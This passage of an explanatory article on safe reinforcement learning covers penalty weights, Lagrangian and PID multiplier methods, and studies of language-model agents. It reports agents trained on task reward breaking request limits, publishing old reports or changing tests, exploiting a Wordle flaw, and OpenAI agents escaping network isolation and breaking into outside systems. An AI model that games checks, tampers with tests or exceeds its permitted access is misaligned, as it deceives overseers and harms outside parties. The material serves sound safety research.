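| Merging traffic | 62% → 73% | 0.77 → 0.74 | 2.76 → 1.07 |

On the highway, collisions fell from 37% to 11% of episodes. Every unsuccessful episode is a collision, so collisions necessarily fall as success rises. The car also drove more slowly. Its average speed dropped from 28.3 to 26.8 metres per second, calculated from a score that is 0 at 20 metres per second and 1 at 30. Anvar and colleagues tested each policy on 100 episodes. With that many, chance in the test episodes is unlikely to explain the highway result, but it could plausibly explain the 11-point gain in merging traffic. They also used a single random seed, so the results don't show how much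 training runs differ from each other.

A success rate of this kind is also a poor measure of how well the agent performs the task. When Anvar and colleagues let a small language model choose the car's actions directly, it avoided collisions in 94% of episodes on the faster-running highway. It did so by driving at nearly the minimum speed and never changing lanes, even though it was instructed to drive at about 30 metres per second when safe.

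In most tasks an episode can fail without a violation, so successes and violations can still rise together. If the warehouse rewards only on-time deliveries without a violation, the shortcut averages a reward of 0.5 and the careful route 0.6, so the robot stays on the careful route without any further penalty. But if the careful route got only 40 of 100 parcels there on time, its average reward would be 0.4, and the robot would switch to the shortcut. Per 100 episodes, 10 more clean deliveries and 50 violations would then replace the 60 late deliveries, raising clean deliveries from 40 to 50 and violations from 0 to 50.

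A violation may also harm the task without ending it. *The One RING* (2024) describes a navigation policy for indoor robots with many different bodies. The policy loses a little reward at every step, and collisions waste steps, so it learns to avoid them even without an explicit collision penalty. This made collisions unlikely to rise with success, but the incentive was weak, and only 46.90% of episodes were collision-free. Adding an explicit penalty of 0.1 raised that share to 60.57% and cut the collision rate from 7.77% to 4.03%.

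Ending the episode at a violation does not always teach an agent to avoid violations. *OptLayer* (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target near an obstacle. A collision ended the episode and subtracted 20 points times a weight from the reward. At a weight of 1, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle. The best strategy was to reach the target quickly for a bonus, then possibly hit the obstacle to begin a new episode. The arm may have had little reward left to lose after collecting the bonus. Weights of 5 and 10 gave similar rewards, but the arm collided half as often at 10. At 50, it stayed near its starting position and ignored further targets.

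### Learning curves with a penalty in force

The arithmetic allows success and violations to rise together under an active penalty, but published learning curves showing this are hard to find. In the nearest example, *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots to walk or run while keeping their average motor torque below 0.4. They multiplied the torque by fixed weights between 0.00001 and 100 and subtracted the result from the reward.

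With weights of 1, 10 and 100, the half-cheetah's torque fell quickly at the start of training, then rose along with the reward between about 100,000 and 500,000 steps. Hu and colleagues also saw torque increase during training in two other robots. The curves show return and average torque, not success rate or the number of unsafe events.

Hu and colleagues blame the rise in violations on a conflict in their training method, which combined reinforcement learning with an evolutionary algorithm. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of policies, copies and varies the best ones, and discards the rest. The reinforcement learning agent trained on the penalised reward, but the evolutionary algorithm selected policies by task reward alone, so most of the recorded experience came from policies that had not been discouraged from using high torque. Their ablation tests partly support this explanation.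 A version of their algorithm that also used torque to select policies had lower violations in four of five tasks than variants without that step or without an adaptive weight.

At the lower weights, a penalty that was too small could explain the rise just as well. With the smallest weights, the half-cheetah scored about 7,500, or 7.5 points per step if an episode lasted the usual 1,000 steps. Each motor's command lies between −1 and 1, so the torque cost is apparently never more than 1 per step. A weight of 1 can therefore take away at most 1 of the 7.5 points, and running fast with high torque still earns far more than it loses. This explanation fails at a weight of 100, where raising the torque cost by just 0.1 takes away 10 points per step, more than the runner could earn. At that weight, the conflict between the two halves of the method is the more likely cause.

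In other experiments, violations fall as reward rises. Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff (2022), in *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning*, trained agents to run the batteries of a house with solar panels. The batteries always had to hold enough energy to supply the house for an hour if the grid failed. One agent had no safeguard for this rule, only a penalty proportional to the shortfall. Its reward gave operating costs and safety corrections a weight of 0.5 each. The agent's average violation fell during training as its reward rose. The reward included the penalty, so part of the rise came from smaller violations rather than cheaper operation. The weight was still too small to make the agent comply. It kept breaking the rule after its reward had levelled off, and its largest shortfall over 50 test days was 0.67 kilowatt-hours.

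The curves in *OptLayer* can't show whether violations rise with task success, because they plot the total number of collisions since the start of training. A total never falls, so it rises alongside the reward even in a run where collisions become rarer.

No published curve seems to show an ordinary reinforcement learning agent with one fixed, non-zero weight becoming steadily more successful and steadily less safe. This is only weak evidence that it seldom happens, because researchers usually search for a good weight before they plot anything. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, for example, compares only settings that had given high reward and few violations in a preliminary search. Runs with too small a weight tend to appear as a single row in a table, if at all.

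Most simulated robots begin with random movements that often break the limits, so violations fall at first under almost any penalty weight, and a later rise may not bring them back to their starting level. A joint rise in success and violations would be easier to see in a run that begins, like the warehouse robot's, with a policy that is already competent and careful.

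## Language-model agents trained on task reward

Before a language model earns any reward on a new task, it can often read the instructions, call the right tools and follow most of the rules. Shen trained copies of one such model, Qwen3.5-4B, with and without a safety penalty. Without the penalty, the agent did more work than it had before training and broke the rules more often.

### Tasks in which breaking a rule pays

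Shen starts each task from a small set of rules that determine what each action does, how much reward the resulting work earns, and which actions break a requirement. One family of tasks involves an API, an interface through which one program uses another's services. The agent has a list of computing jobs and a deadline. It can run each job locally or send it to an external service, which uses up some requests. The work order sets a limit on total requests, but nothing stops the agent from exceeding it, and the extra jobs are real work that earns reward. Switching accounts doesn't help the agent stay within the limit, because the simulator keeps the whole history of requests.

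Before a task enters the collection, Shen uses two test runs to check that an agent can reach the minimum goal within the rules and that some violation earns a higher reward than any compliant run could. The second point is hard to establish by trying compliant runs one at a time, so he calculates the best compliant reward, or an upper bound where he can't calculate it exactly. For some API tasks, he gets the bound by ignoring some other restrictions, such as dependencies between jobs. Ignoring restrictions can't lower the best possible reward, so a violating run that beats the bound also beats every compliant run.

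Another language model then turns the rules into a realistic job with its own documents, tools and vocabulary. The agent sees only this version, which states the requirements explicitly and offers no tool for changing the checks. Shen produced at least 807 different tasks this way, at an estimated two cents each.

Many of the tasks come in two versions that differ only in what the agent may do. In an API task, for example, the jobs, deadline and reward are the same in both versions, but the restricted version's allowance is too small for the most productive plan, while the authorised version's is large enough to follow that plan without breaking a rule. If an agent starts to do more work in the authorised version, it has therefore become more capable. In the restricted version, the extra work may come from greater capability, violations or both.

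### Group-relative training with a binary penalty

Shen used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training language models. It works in four steps:

1. The current model makes several attempts at the same task, eight in Shen's case.
2. Each complete attempt receives a single score.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the attempt's advantage.
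4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the text and tool calls in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less probable.

In the basic form of GRPO, every action in an attempt gets the same advantage. If an attempt that includes a violation scores well, training makes the violation more likely along with the useful work.

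Suppose three of the eight attempts exceed the allowance and earn 0.9 each, while the other five comply and earn 0.7 each. (These figures are invented, and the advantages below omit the division by the standard deviation, which doesn't change their signs.) The average is 0.775, so the violating attempts have an advantage of +0.125 and the compliant ones −0.075, and the update makes violations more likely. If the designer subtracts λ = 1 from each violating attempt, those attempts score −0.1 and the average drops to 0.4. The advantages are now −0.5 and +0.3, and the same algorithm makes violations less likely.

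This only works if the group contains both kinds of attempt. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a paper on language models that act as judges during training, observes that GRPO can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. The paper cites a case in which one judge accepted wrong answers at a high rate in fixed tests, yet the trained policy never exploited that judge. A policy did exploit a more accurate judge derived from the first.

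The penalty likewise has no effect when every attempt breaks the rule. If all eight attempts violate and earn between 0.8 and 1.0, subtracting a penalty of 1 from each also lowers the average by 1, so every advantage stays the same. The update still favours the violating attempt with the highest task reward. Raising λ to 10 or 100 changes nothing, because the larger penalty cancels in the same way. A single compliant attempt is enough for the penalty to affect the update. If seven attempts violate and earn 0.9 and one complies and earns 0.7, the average penalised score is 0, so the compliant attempt has an advantage of +0.7 and the others −0.1.

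The signal disappears more often as the agent's violation rate rises. If each attempt violates independently with probability v, a share v⁸ of groups contains no compliant attempt. That is about 3 groups in 100,000 at a violation rate of 27%, a tenth of groups at 75%, and about half at 92%. Real tasks differ in how tempting the shortcut is, which makes such groups more common than the formula suggests. A graded penalty would still distinguish between attempts in these groups, since exceeding the allowance by one request would incur a smaller penalty than exceeding it by ten.

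### More work and more violations without a penalty

The figures below come from Shen's API tasks, with 48 attempts for each version of the agent in each setting. Real work is the value of the jobs the agent actually completed, as a fraction of the value of all the jobs.

| | Untrained | Trained on task reward only | Trained with penalty, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real work, authorised tasks | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |
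| Real work, restricted tasks | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Attempts with a violation, restricted tasks | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Attempts completed safely, restricted tasks | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Attempts with a profitable violation, restricted tasks | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |

Training on task reward made the agent more capable. When it was allowed to use more requests, the amount of work it did rose from 0.834 to 0.999. Its work also rose in the restricted tasks, but partly through requests it was not allowed to use. The success rate was 100% for all three versions, so violations rose with the amount of work, and with the return, rather than with the success rate.

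Success and violations rose together here with no penalty (λ = 0). The only other weight Shen tried was λ = 1, so his experiment doesn't show whether they would also have risen together under a small positive weight. The condition for a joint rise predicts that they would if λ were smaller than the gain from the shortcut.

The agent trained with the penalty did only slightly better on the restricted tasks than before training (0.689 against 0.675). Most of its improvement showed only in the authorised tasks, perhaps because the smaller allowance in the restricted tasks left little room for improvement. In one pair of tasks, it made 9 external requests and completed 0.708 of the work under the smaller allowance, and made 17 requests and completed all of the work under the larger one. The agent had therefore learned to use as many requests as it was allowed, rather than to avoid them.

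The penalised agent still committed violations in 4 of 48 restricted attempts. Too small a penalty is unlikely to be the cause, because the task rewards Shen reports lie between 0 and 1, so a penalty of 1 removes about as much as an attempt can earn. None of the four attempts earned more than a compliant run could have. The violations look more like mistakes, such as losing count of requests, than shortcuts.

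Some of the violations that training produced were new. In nine of twelve API tasks, the untrained model committed no violations in four attempts per task. After training on task reward alone, the agent committed violations in 32 of 36 attempts at those nine tasks and gained reward from them each time. Four attempts can easily miss occasional behavior, so the untrained model may already have used the shortcut sometimes. The agent may also have learned the shortcut on other tasks and applied it to these nine.

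### When the reward itself is wrong

In the API tasks, the reward measures real output, so anyone who checked the work would have found a real improvement. In Shen's reporting task, however, the reward depends on a published report. The agent has to repair faulty software and publish evidence that the repair passes its tests, but it can earn the reward by publishing an old report or by changing the tests.

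Training on task reward alone brought the reported score close to its maximum, but actual repair work in the authorised version fell from 0.926 to 0.208. In the restricted version, attempts with a profitable violation rose from 1 of 48 to all 48. An agent that Shen trained with the penalty committed no violations in 48 restricted attempts and completed 0.813 of the repair work when authorised. The penalty thus prevented the collapse in repair work, but the agent still repaired less than the untrained model had. That is understandable, because the task reward still depended on reports and the penalty only ruled out certain ways of producing them.

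Inspecting the software would have exposed the problem in the reporting task, but not in the API tasks, where the jobs were correct and the violation was in how the agent completed them. A company that tests only the finished work would have judged the task-only API agent the best of the three.

### A quarter of the tasks was enough

In Shen's experiment, making conflicts between reward and rules rarer in training reduced violations but did not eliminate them. He trained two agents on the same 64 underlying tasks and for the same amount of training. When every task was restricted, the agent committed profitable violations in 81.3% of restricted API attempts. When only a quarter of the tasks were restricted and the rest were authorised, so that the same behaviour broke no rule, the rate was 18.8%. The two agents performed almost equally well on authorised tasks, completing 0.983 and 0.999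 of the work.

More training removed most of this advantage, so reducing the share of conflicts delayed the violations but did not prevent them. After 128 updates with the same 25% mixture, profitable violations reached 97.9% on API tasks and 83.3% on Allocation tasks, in which the agent distributes resources over several periods and must stay within a spending limit. The run had used 2,048 attempts at 256 different tasks, so roughly 500 attempts at restricted tasks were enough to teach the agent the shortcut.

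The authorised tasks probably did little to counteract the shortcut. Making many external requests is legitimate in those tasks and earns more reward, so training on them strengthens much the same habit. To unlearn the habit in restricted tasks, the agent would need a signal that the allowance matters, and the task reward provides none.

### Repairing an agent that already violates

Shen also continued training an agent that had already learned shortcuts, in one run on task reward alone and in another with the penalty.

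| Attempts with a violation, out of 48 | Continued on task reward | Continued with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| API | 44 | 34 |
| Allocation | 43 | 31 |
| Workshop (Allocation tasks in a new setting) | 46 | 35 |

The penalty reduced violations, and the agent remained just as useful when authorised. It scored 0.995 on API work, compared with 1.000 without the penalty, and 0.767 on Allocation work, compared with 0.661. But it still committed violations in about two thirds or more of restricted attempts. The agent trained with the penalty from the beginning did so in only 4 of 48 API attempts, although on a somewhat different set of tasks.

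The weakness of group-relative training may be part of the reason, though this is an inference that Shen does not test. If the agent violated in about 44 of 48 attempts when the penalised training began, around half of its groups would have contained no compliant attempt, and the penalty would have had no effect in those groups. A simpler possibility is that the penalised training was too short. A designer could tell the two apart by recording how many groups consist entirely of violations. If many do, adding a compliant attempt to each of them should reduce violations faster.

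The order of training seems to matter a great deal. When an agent violates safety constraints in a quarter of its attempts, the algorithm has plenty of compliant behaviour to reinforce, but once the agent violates them almost every time, the algorithm has much less, even with the same penalty.

### How far the results reach

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* is a preprint by a single author. Each figure in its main API comparison comes from 48 attempts, two at each of 24 tasks, and each figure in its repair experiment comes from four attempts at each of 12 tasks. Attempts at the same task tend to turn out alike, so they provide less information than attempts at 48 separate tasks would. Differences as large as those between 8%, 27% and 75% are still very unlikely to be due to chance in the test attempts. They could reflect chance in training, however, because each figure describes one trained agent,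 and a second training run with the same settings might have given different results.

The model is also small. Shen expects stronger models may start out safer and cope better with simple rules like a request limit. He also suspects they could learn subtler violations in more complicated work, but he didn't have the computing power to test this.

The 75% figure shows that training on task reward can teach an agent to take a shortcut it has been told not to take. It does not estimate how often commercial agents break rules, because every conflict task was designed to include a violation that increases the reward, and nobody knows how many tasks in ordinary training data include one.

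The penalty's good results depend on an unusually accurate check for violations. The same program applies the penalty in training and counts violations in the test, so a violation it missed would neither lower the reward nor appear in the results. This probably matters little in a simulator that records every request. An office has no such complete record, so a penalty there would have to rely on a check that misses some violations and wrongly reports others.

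### Whether safety training lasts

In Shen's experiment, rewarding useful work made a fairly careful model much less careful. Plaut (2026) found a seemingly opposite result in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*. He trained four language models first to be safe and then to be helpful, and on average they kept 84% of their safety gains.

Plaut used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model is the agent and another simulates the software tools. A third model scores each run from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness. Most of the requests are legitimate but leave out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin but doesn't give the new dose. Before safety training, one of the agent models guessed 1,500 milligrams, entered it in the patient's record, and scored 1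 for safety. After safety training, it asked for the dose and scored 3.

The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO). It uses pairs of recorded runs on the same task, where one run scored clearly higher than the other. Training makes the better run more probable relative to the worse one, while a further term keeps the model close to its starting point. The agent makes no new attempts during training.

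To measure how much safety survives, Plaut compares three versions of a model: one trained on safety only (S), one on helpfulness only (H), and one on safety and then helpfulness (S,H). The persistence of safety is

[Safety(S,H) − Safety(H)] / [Safety(S) − Safety(H)].

If S scored 2.5 for safety and H scored 1.5, a score of 2.34 for S,H would give 84%. A value of 0% would mean that helpfulness training had erased the safety gains from the earlier training. The measured values ranged from 64% to 105% across the four models and two training settings. Models trained for helpfulness first and safety second kept only 4% to 11% of their helpfulness gains on average.

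The two experiments most likely had different results because their incentives differed. In Shen's restricted tasks, some run with a violation always earns more than any compliant run. In the recordings that Plaut used, safety and helpfulness were almost uncorrelated, so a pair chosen for helpfulness did not consistently favour the less safe run. Much of the helpfulness training may therefore have given the agents no incentive to act less safely.

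The training methods also differ. A reinforcement learning agent can find a shortcut that gets more reward and use it more often in the next round, which gives the algorithm more examples to reinforce. Under DPO the recordings stay the same, so this feedback loop doesn't occur. The order of training is also reversed, since Shen applied the penalty to an agent that had already learned to violate. He never trained a penalised agent on task reward afterwards, which would test whether the penalty's effect persists when safety and task reward actually conflict.

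A less encouraging explanation for the 84% is that the helpfulness training was weak for some unrelated reason. Plaut considers this unlikely but hasn't ruled it out. Weak helpfulness training would leave safety intact when it came second and be easily overwritten when it came first, which matches his results. His models also never became both safe and helpful. Across all the training methods, higher scores on one went with lower scores on the other (R² = 0.77), even when the training aimed at both at once and the recordings included runs that did well on both.

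### Whether it transfers to new tasks

Training can cover only some of the tasks an agent will meet. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue that safe behaviour is harder to carry over to new tasks than the ability to do them, and that better training methods won't entirely solve this.

The proof concerns a simple control problem in which every task has an ideal controller. The Lipschitz constant measures how sharply that controller can change when the task changes slightly. It is the largest possible ratio of the change in the controller to the change in the task. Under certain technical conditions, this constant can be arbitrarily larger if the controller must also withstand worst-case disturbances. An agent that has learned the safe solution to one task can then infer less from it about the safe solution to a similar task.

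Slutzky and colleagues also trained agents to copy a teacher. The agents included a simulated quadcopter and a language model that did customer-management work. On the training tasks, the agents copied a safe teacher about as easily as one that ignored safety. On new tasks, copying the safe teacher was considerably harder. The researchers measured the distance between the agent's actions and the teacher's, which differs from a violation rate because an agent could depart from a safe teacher's actions without breaking any rule.

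Shen reports that safety transfers, and his figures support this when the comparison is with an agent trained only on task reward. Compared with the untrained model, the benefit shrinks as the tasks become less like those in training.

| Attempts with a violation | Untrained | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| API tasks of the kind used in training | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| API tasks with a separate limit for each account | 34.4% | 81.3% | 15.6% |
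| Releases in which the rules for evidence change midway | 32.8% | 46.9% | 10.9% |
| Releases in which permissions change as well | 57.8% | 54.7% | 43.8% |
| Allocation, after training only on the reporting task | 60.4% | 75.0% | 56.3% |

In the release tasks, the agent has to publish a correct result together with valid test evidence and a valid approval. Although the agent had trained only on Allocation and API tasks, the penalty still cut violations by two thirds compared with the untrained model when the rules for evidence changed. When permissions changed too, the reduction was only about a quarter. In the last row it was 7%, a difference of 2 attempts out of 48, which is too small to count as an improvement. The penalty did prevent the increase in violations that task-only training caused there.

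All versions of the agent completed all the real work in both kinds of release task. So the ability to do the job carried over fully but safety only partly, much as Slutzky and colleagues would predict. The comparison is imperfect because the last two kinds of task were also harder for the untrained model to do safely.

The two papers seem to disagree mainly because they make different comparisons. A penalty can make an agent safer on new tasks than it would have been without one, as Shen found, even if the agent's safety transfers less well than its skill. The training methods also differ, since Shen's agent learned from the consequences of its own attempts, while Slutzky and colleagues trained theirs to copy a teacher.

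Violations can spread to new tasks. Shen took an agent trained on the reporting task without a penalty and had it play games with known flaws. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, the agent entered only "SMA". A flaw in the program filled in the last two letters of the answer, "smash", and awarded full marks. Across 25 games, the games' own detectors flagged 68% of this agent's runs and 32% of the untrained model's. Shen selected these games as illustrations, so the percentages don't describe the agent's behaviour in general.

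### Side effects that the reward ignores

In Shen's conflict tasks, a violation earns more reward than compliance. Other violations don't affect the reward, so training on it does not discourage them. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, looked for such cases in two sets of tasks used to test and train agents. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, such as a payment app, and WorkArena consists of office tasks in a web browser. Verifiers are programs that check whether an agent has completed a task, and their results often serve as the reward.

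In one AppWorld task, the agent has to send payment requests to colleagues who haven't paid their share of a dinner. Abrich took a correct solution, which sends three requests, and repeated the last one, so one colleague received the same request twice. The verifier accepted the result because it checked that each person had received the right request but didn't count the requests. Abrich examined 48 tasks and confirmed this kind of error in six: all three variants of this task and all three variants of a task about queuing songs.

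The WorkArena verifier was supposed to detect when an agent filled in a field it had not been asked to change. A script on the web page recorded such changes, but submitting the form loaded a new page, and the record usually disappeared before the verifier checked for it. When the verifier ran only once, after submission, it accepted all 36 forms with an unrequested entry. Running it after every step caught many of these entries, but not those in a text or reference field that the agent filled in last.

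Three published training methods use the AppWorld tests as their reward and train on a set of tasks that includes the dinner task. All three would give an attempt with the duplicate request full reward. Under GRPO, that attempt would have the same advantage as a correct one, so training would neither encourage the duplicate nor correct it. The break-even weight for such a violation is zero, so even the smallest penalty would discourage it if the verifier recorded the violation. Abrich repaired the AppWorld tests by making them count the new records, so a duplicate now fails the task. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct solutions.

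Abrich trained no agent, so we don't know whether one would pick up these habits. AppWorld's published test runs suggest that agents sometimes repeat a request on their own. Of 249 runs that created a payment request, 29 sent the same call twice, although in most of these the second call may not have gone through. All 29 runs failed for various reasons, so none earned undeserved credit.

### Incidents and guidance from OpenAI

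Comparable behaviour has occurred in much larger models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents looking for solutions to their tasks got around their network isolation and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On its alignment blog, OpenAI also describes reward-seeking, in which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader will reward. At some point during training, several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward.

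OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and describes its current advice as initial guidelines.

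According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommends that developers avoid reinforcing reward hacks (unintended ways of earning reward) and adjust their graders to penalise models that try to exploit a test environment. It also recommends that people and AI agents review the training tasks for flaws. Shen's mixtures suggest that such a review is worthwhile but must be thorough, because conflicts in a quarter of the tasks were enough to cause the problem in the long run.

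If an agent is penalised only for exploits that a detector catches, it may learn exploits that the detector misses. Similarly, many developers monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. If the grader could also see this reasoning and marked the model down for it, the model might learn to stop writing down its plans while still carrying them out. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI therefore advises developers to hide the chain of thought from automated graders.

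Other measures limit the damage when the reward has failed, including stronger isolation during training, tamper-proof records of the agent's actions, and live monitoring that can automatically pause a run. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also called training without live internet access the responsible approach for frontier models.

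An incident proves that a model is capable of a violation, but without violation rates it doesn't show whether training made violations more common. Ten break-ins in 1,000 attempts is a far higher rate than ten in 10 million, and a company that improves its monitoring may report more incidents even as its models become safer. To find out whether violations rose with task success, a laboratory would have to give the model the same tasks before and after training, apply the same checks and publish both violation rates. It would also have to state whether the reward already included a penalty for the behaviour, and how large it was. Otherwise outsiders can't tell whether the agent was trained without a penalty or with one that was too small.

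## Adjusting the penalty weight until a limit is met

A designer who knows how many violations are acceptable, but not which penalty weight will produce that level, can have the training algorithm search for the weight. The standard way to do this is the Lagrangian method, which *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the most widely used approach to safe reinforcement learning. The designer chooses the limit d, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty weight λ, now called the multiplier, while it trains the policy.

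### The update rule

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The agent runs a batch of episodes with its current policy.
2. The algorithm measures the average cost J_c of the batch.
3. It replaces λ with max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where the step size η is a small positive number. The multiplier therefore rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below, but never drops below zero.
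4. It updates the policy on the penalised reward r − λc, and the next round begins.

The rule comes from writing the constrained problem as a single formula:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

If a policy's cost is above d, the bracket is positive, and a large enough λ makes the whole expression arbitrarily low. If the cost is at or below d, the lowest value is J_r, reached at λ = 0. The policy with the highest minimum is therefore the one with the highest return among those within the limit. Setting η = 0 keeps λ constant, which gives a fixed penalty.

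In the warehouse robot example, the limit is d = 0.2 violations per episode and η = 0.6. For simplicity, we assume that in every round the robot switches completely to whichever route has the higher penalised reward.

| Round | λ | Route | Violations per episode | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | shortcut | 0.5 | +0.18 |
| 2 | 0.18 | shortcut | 0.5 | +0.18 |
| 3 | 0.36 | shortcut | 0.5 | +0.18 |
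| 4 | 0.54 | shortcut | 0.5 | +0.18 |
| 5 | 0.72 | shortcut | 0.5 | +0.18 |
| 6 | 0.90 | careful | 0 | −0.12 |
| 7 | 0.78 | shortcut | 0.5 | +0.18 |
| 8 | 0.96 | careful | 0 | −0.12 |
| 9 | 0.84 | careful | 0 | −0.12 |
| 10 | 0.72 | shortcut | 0.5 | +0.18 |

The robot exceeds the limit in each of the first five rounds. Because λ usually starts at zero, training begins like a run without a penalty, and violations can rise along with success, well past the limit, before λ is large enough to have much effect. A designer can start λ higher. That starting value is a guess, like a fixed weight, but training can correct it later.

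The choice of optimiser also affects how soon λ reacts. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes an implementation that updates λ with Adam, a common optimiser that rescales its steps. The first step is therefore the same size whether the cost is slightly or far above the limit.

### A mixture that no fixed weight selects

From round 5 onwards, the table repeats every five rounds, and the robot takes the shortcut in two of them. Over each cycle, it averages 0.2 violations per episode, which is exactly the limit, and its success rate averages 0.76.

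No policy within the limit does better, because a limit of 0.2 violations per episode allows the shortcut in at most 40% of episodes. With a fixed weight below the break-even value of 0.8, the robot always takes the shortcut and commits 0.5 violations per episode. With a higher weight, it commits none but delivers 16 fewer parcels per 100 than the limit allows. At exactly 0.8, all mixtures score the same, so maximizing the score does not favor this one over taking the shortcut every time.

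The ideal multiplier also measures how much return the site gives up by tightening the limit. The best return within the limit is 0.6 + 0.8d for any d up to 0.5, so tightening the limit lowers the return by λ = 0.8 per unit. Lowering d from 0.2 to 0.1 would mean 8 fewer deliveries per 100. If λ keeps growing without leveling off, the limit may be impossible to meet.

However, the robot mixes the routes only on average over rounds. In each round it follows one route, so an engineer who stops training after round 7 gets a robot that always takes the shortcut.

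### What zero duality gap does and doesn't guarantee

The algorithm in effect solves the formula in the opposite order. For each λ, it searches for the policy with the highest score, J_r − λ(J_c − d), and it moves λ towards the value that makes this highest score as low as possible. This minimum is never below the best return within the limit, but in many optimisation problems it is higher. The difference is the duality gap.

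In the warehouse, the shortcut scores 1.0 − 0.3λ and the careful route scores 0.6 + 0.2λ. The larger of the two scores is lowest at λ = 0.8, where both equal 0.76. The best return within the limit is also 0.76, so the gap is zero.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that this holds generally under three conditions. Rewards and costs must be bounded, some policy must stay strictly below every limit (Slater's condition), and the agent must be free to use any policy, including random ones. The proof relies on mixing policies. For any point on the line between two policies' returns and costs, there is a third policy with exactly that return and cost. The curve of best return against the limit therefore has no dents that a weighted sum of return and cost would miss.

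A neural network can't represent every policy, but if it can approximate each one to within an error ε, the gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Paternain and colleagues caution that commonly used networks often output only the average action and sometimes its spread, which isn't flexible enough for this result to apply.

In a test of the method, an agent had to cross a grid by one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. It learned to use the safe bridge. The gap nearly vanished when the algorithm found the best path exactly for every λ, but shrank more slowly when the algorithm made only one small policy update per round, as most real algorithms do.

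The theorem shows that two scores are equal, though, and an engineer needs a policy. Knowing that the best return is 0.76 and the ideal multiplier is 0.8 doesn't help the engineer choose among the warehouse mixtures, because they all tie at that multiplier. The convergence proof in the same paper has a similar gap. It bounds the score that λ reaches after a number of rounds, but not the cost of the policy in use at that point.

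The same four researchers gave an example of the problem in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). An agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the task. But if both penalty weights are below 1, the best policy is to return to the base as often as possible, and if either weight is above 1, the best policy is to stay forever in the region with the higher weight. If both weights equal 1, every policy scores the same.

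Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that if λ keeps changing, the agent's behaviour averaged over the whole run meets the limits and earns close to the best return. The policy from any single round may do neither. This problem disappears if only one policy is best at the ideal value of λ, but they expect several policies to tie for best in many problems, because constrained problems often need random policies, while problems with fixed weights always have a non-random solution.

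One remedy is to save the policy from every round and pick one at random for each episode, but this is impractical when it means storing thousands of large networks. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead give λ to the policy as an extra input and keep updating λ after training. In their experiment, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions, and it met all four minimums in each of 100 test runs.

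In the warehouse, λ would rise after too many recent violations, making the robot return to the careful route. Violations would meet the limit on average, but people working there while the robot was taking the shortcut would still face 0.5 violations per episode.

### Overshoot, oscillation and PID control

In real training the policy takes many updates to change, so the effect of the multiplier λ comes late. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained their three-location agent with small policy updates, λ passed its threshold after about 382,000 rounds, but the agent's behaviour switched only after about 390,000. λ kept growing in between, so the later correction was larger than necessary.

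*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* explains the resulting oscillations with control theory. The ordinary multiplier λ is a running total of past excess cost, so it acts as what engineers call integral control. This total peaks just as the cost comes down to the limit, so the penalty keeps pushing the cost down. λ then falls while the cost is below the limit, until λ is too low to keep the cost from exceeding the limit again.

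The paper's remedy is PID control, a standard technique in machines such as thermostats, which adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one:

λ = max(0, K_I·I + K_P(J_c − d) + K_D·max(0, J_c − J_c,previous)).

Here I is the running total of J_c − d, kept at or above zero, and each of the three constants K sets the strength of one term. The proportional term depends on how far the cost is from the limit now. The derivative term depends on how much the cost has just risen, and it can raise λ before the cost reaches the limit.

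The table shows the effect of the proportional term on one invented series of costs, with d = 0.2, K_I = 0.6 and no derivative term.

| Batch | Average cost | λ, integral only | λ with K_P = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

With the proportional term, λ is high from the first batch and is already falling in the third, when the cost is still above the limit. With only the integral term, λ peaks in the third batch and barely drops in the fourth.

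The experiments used Safety Gym. With a simulated four-legged robot that had to press buttons, the standard method produced large swings in cost at limits from 50 to 200. The proportional term damped these swings, and the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

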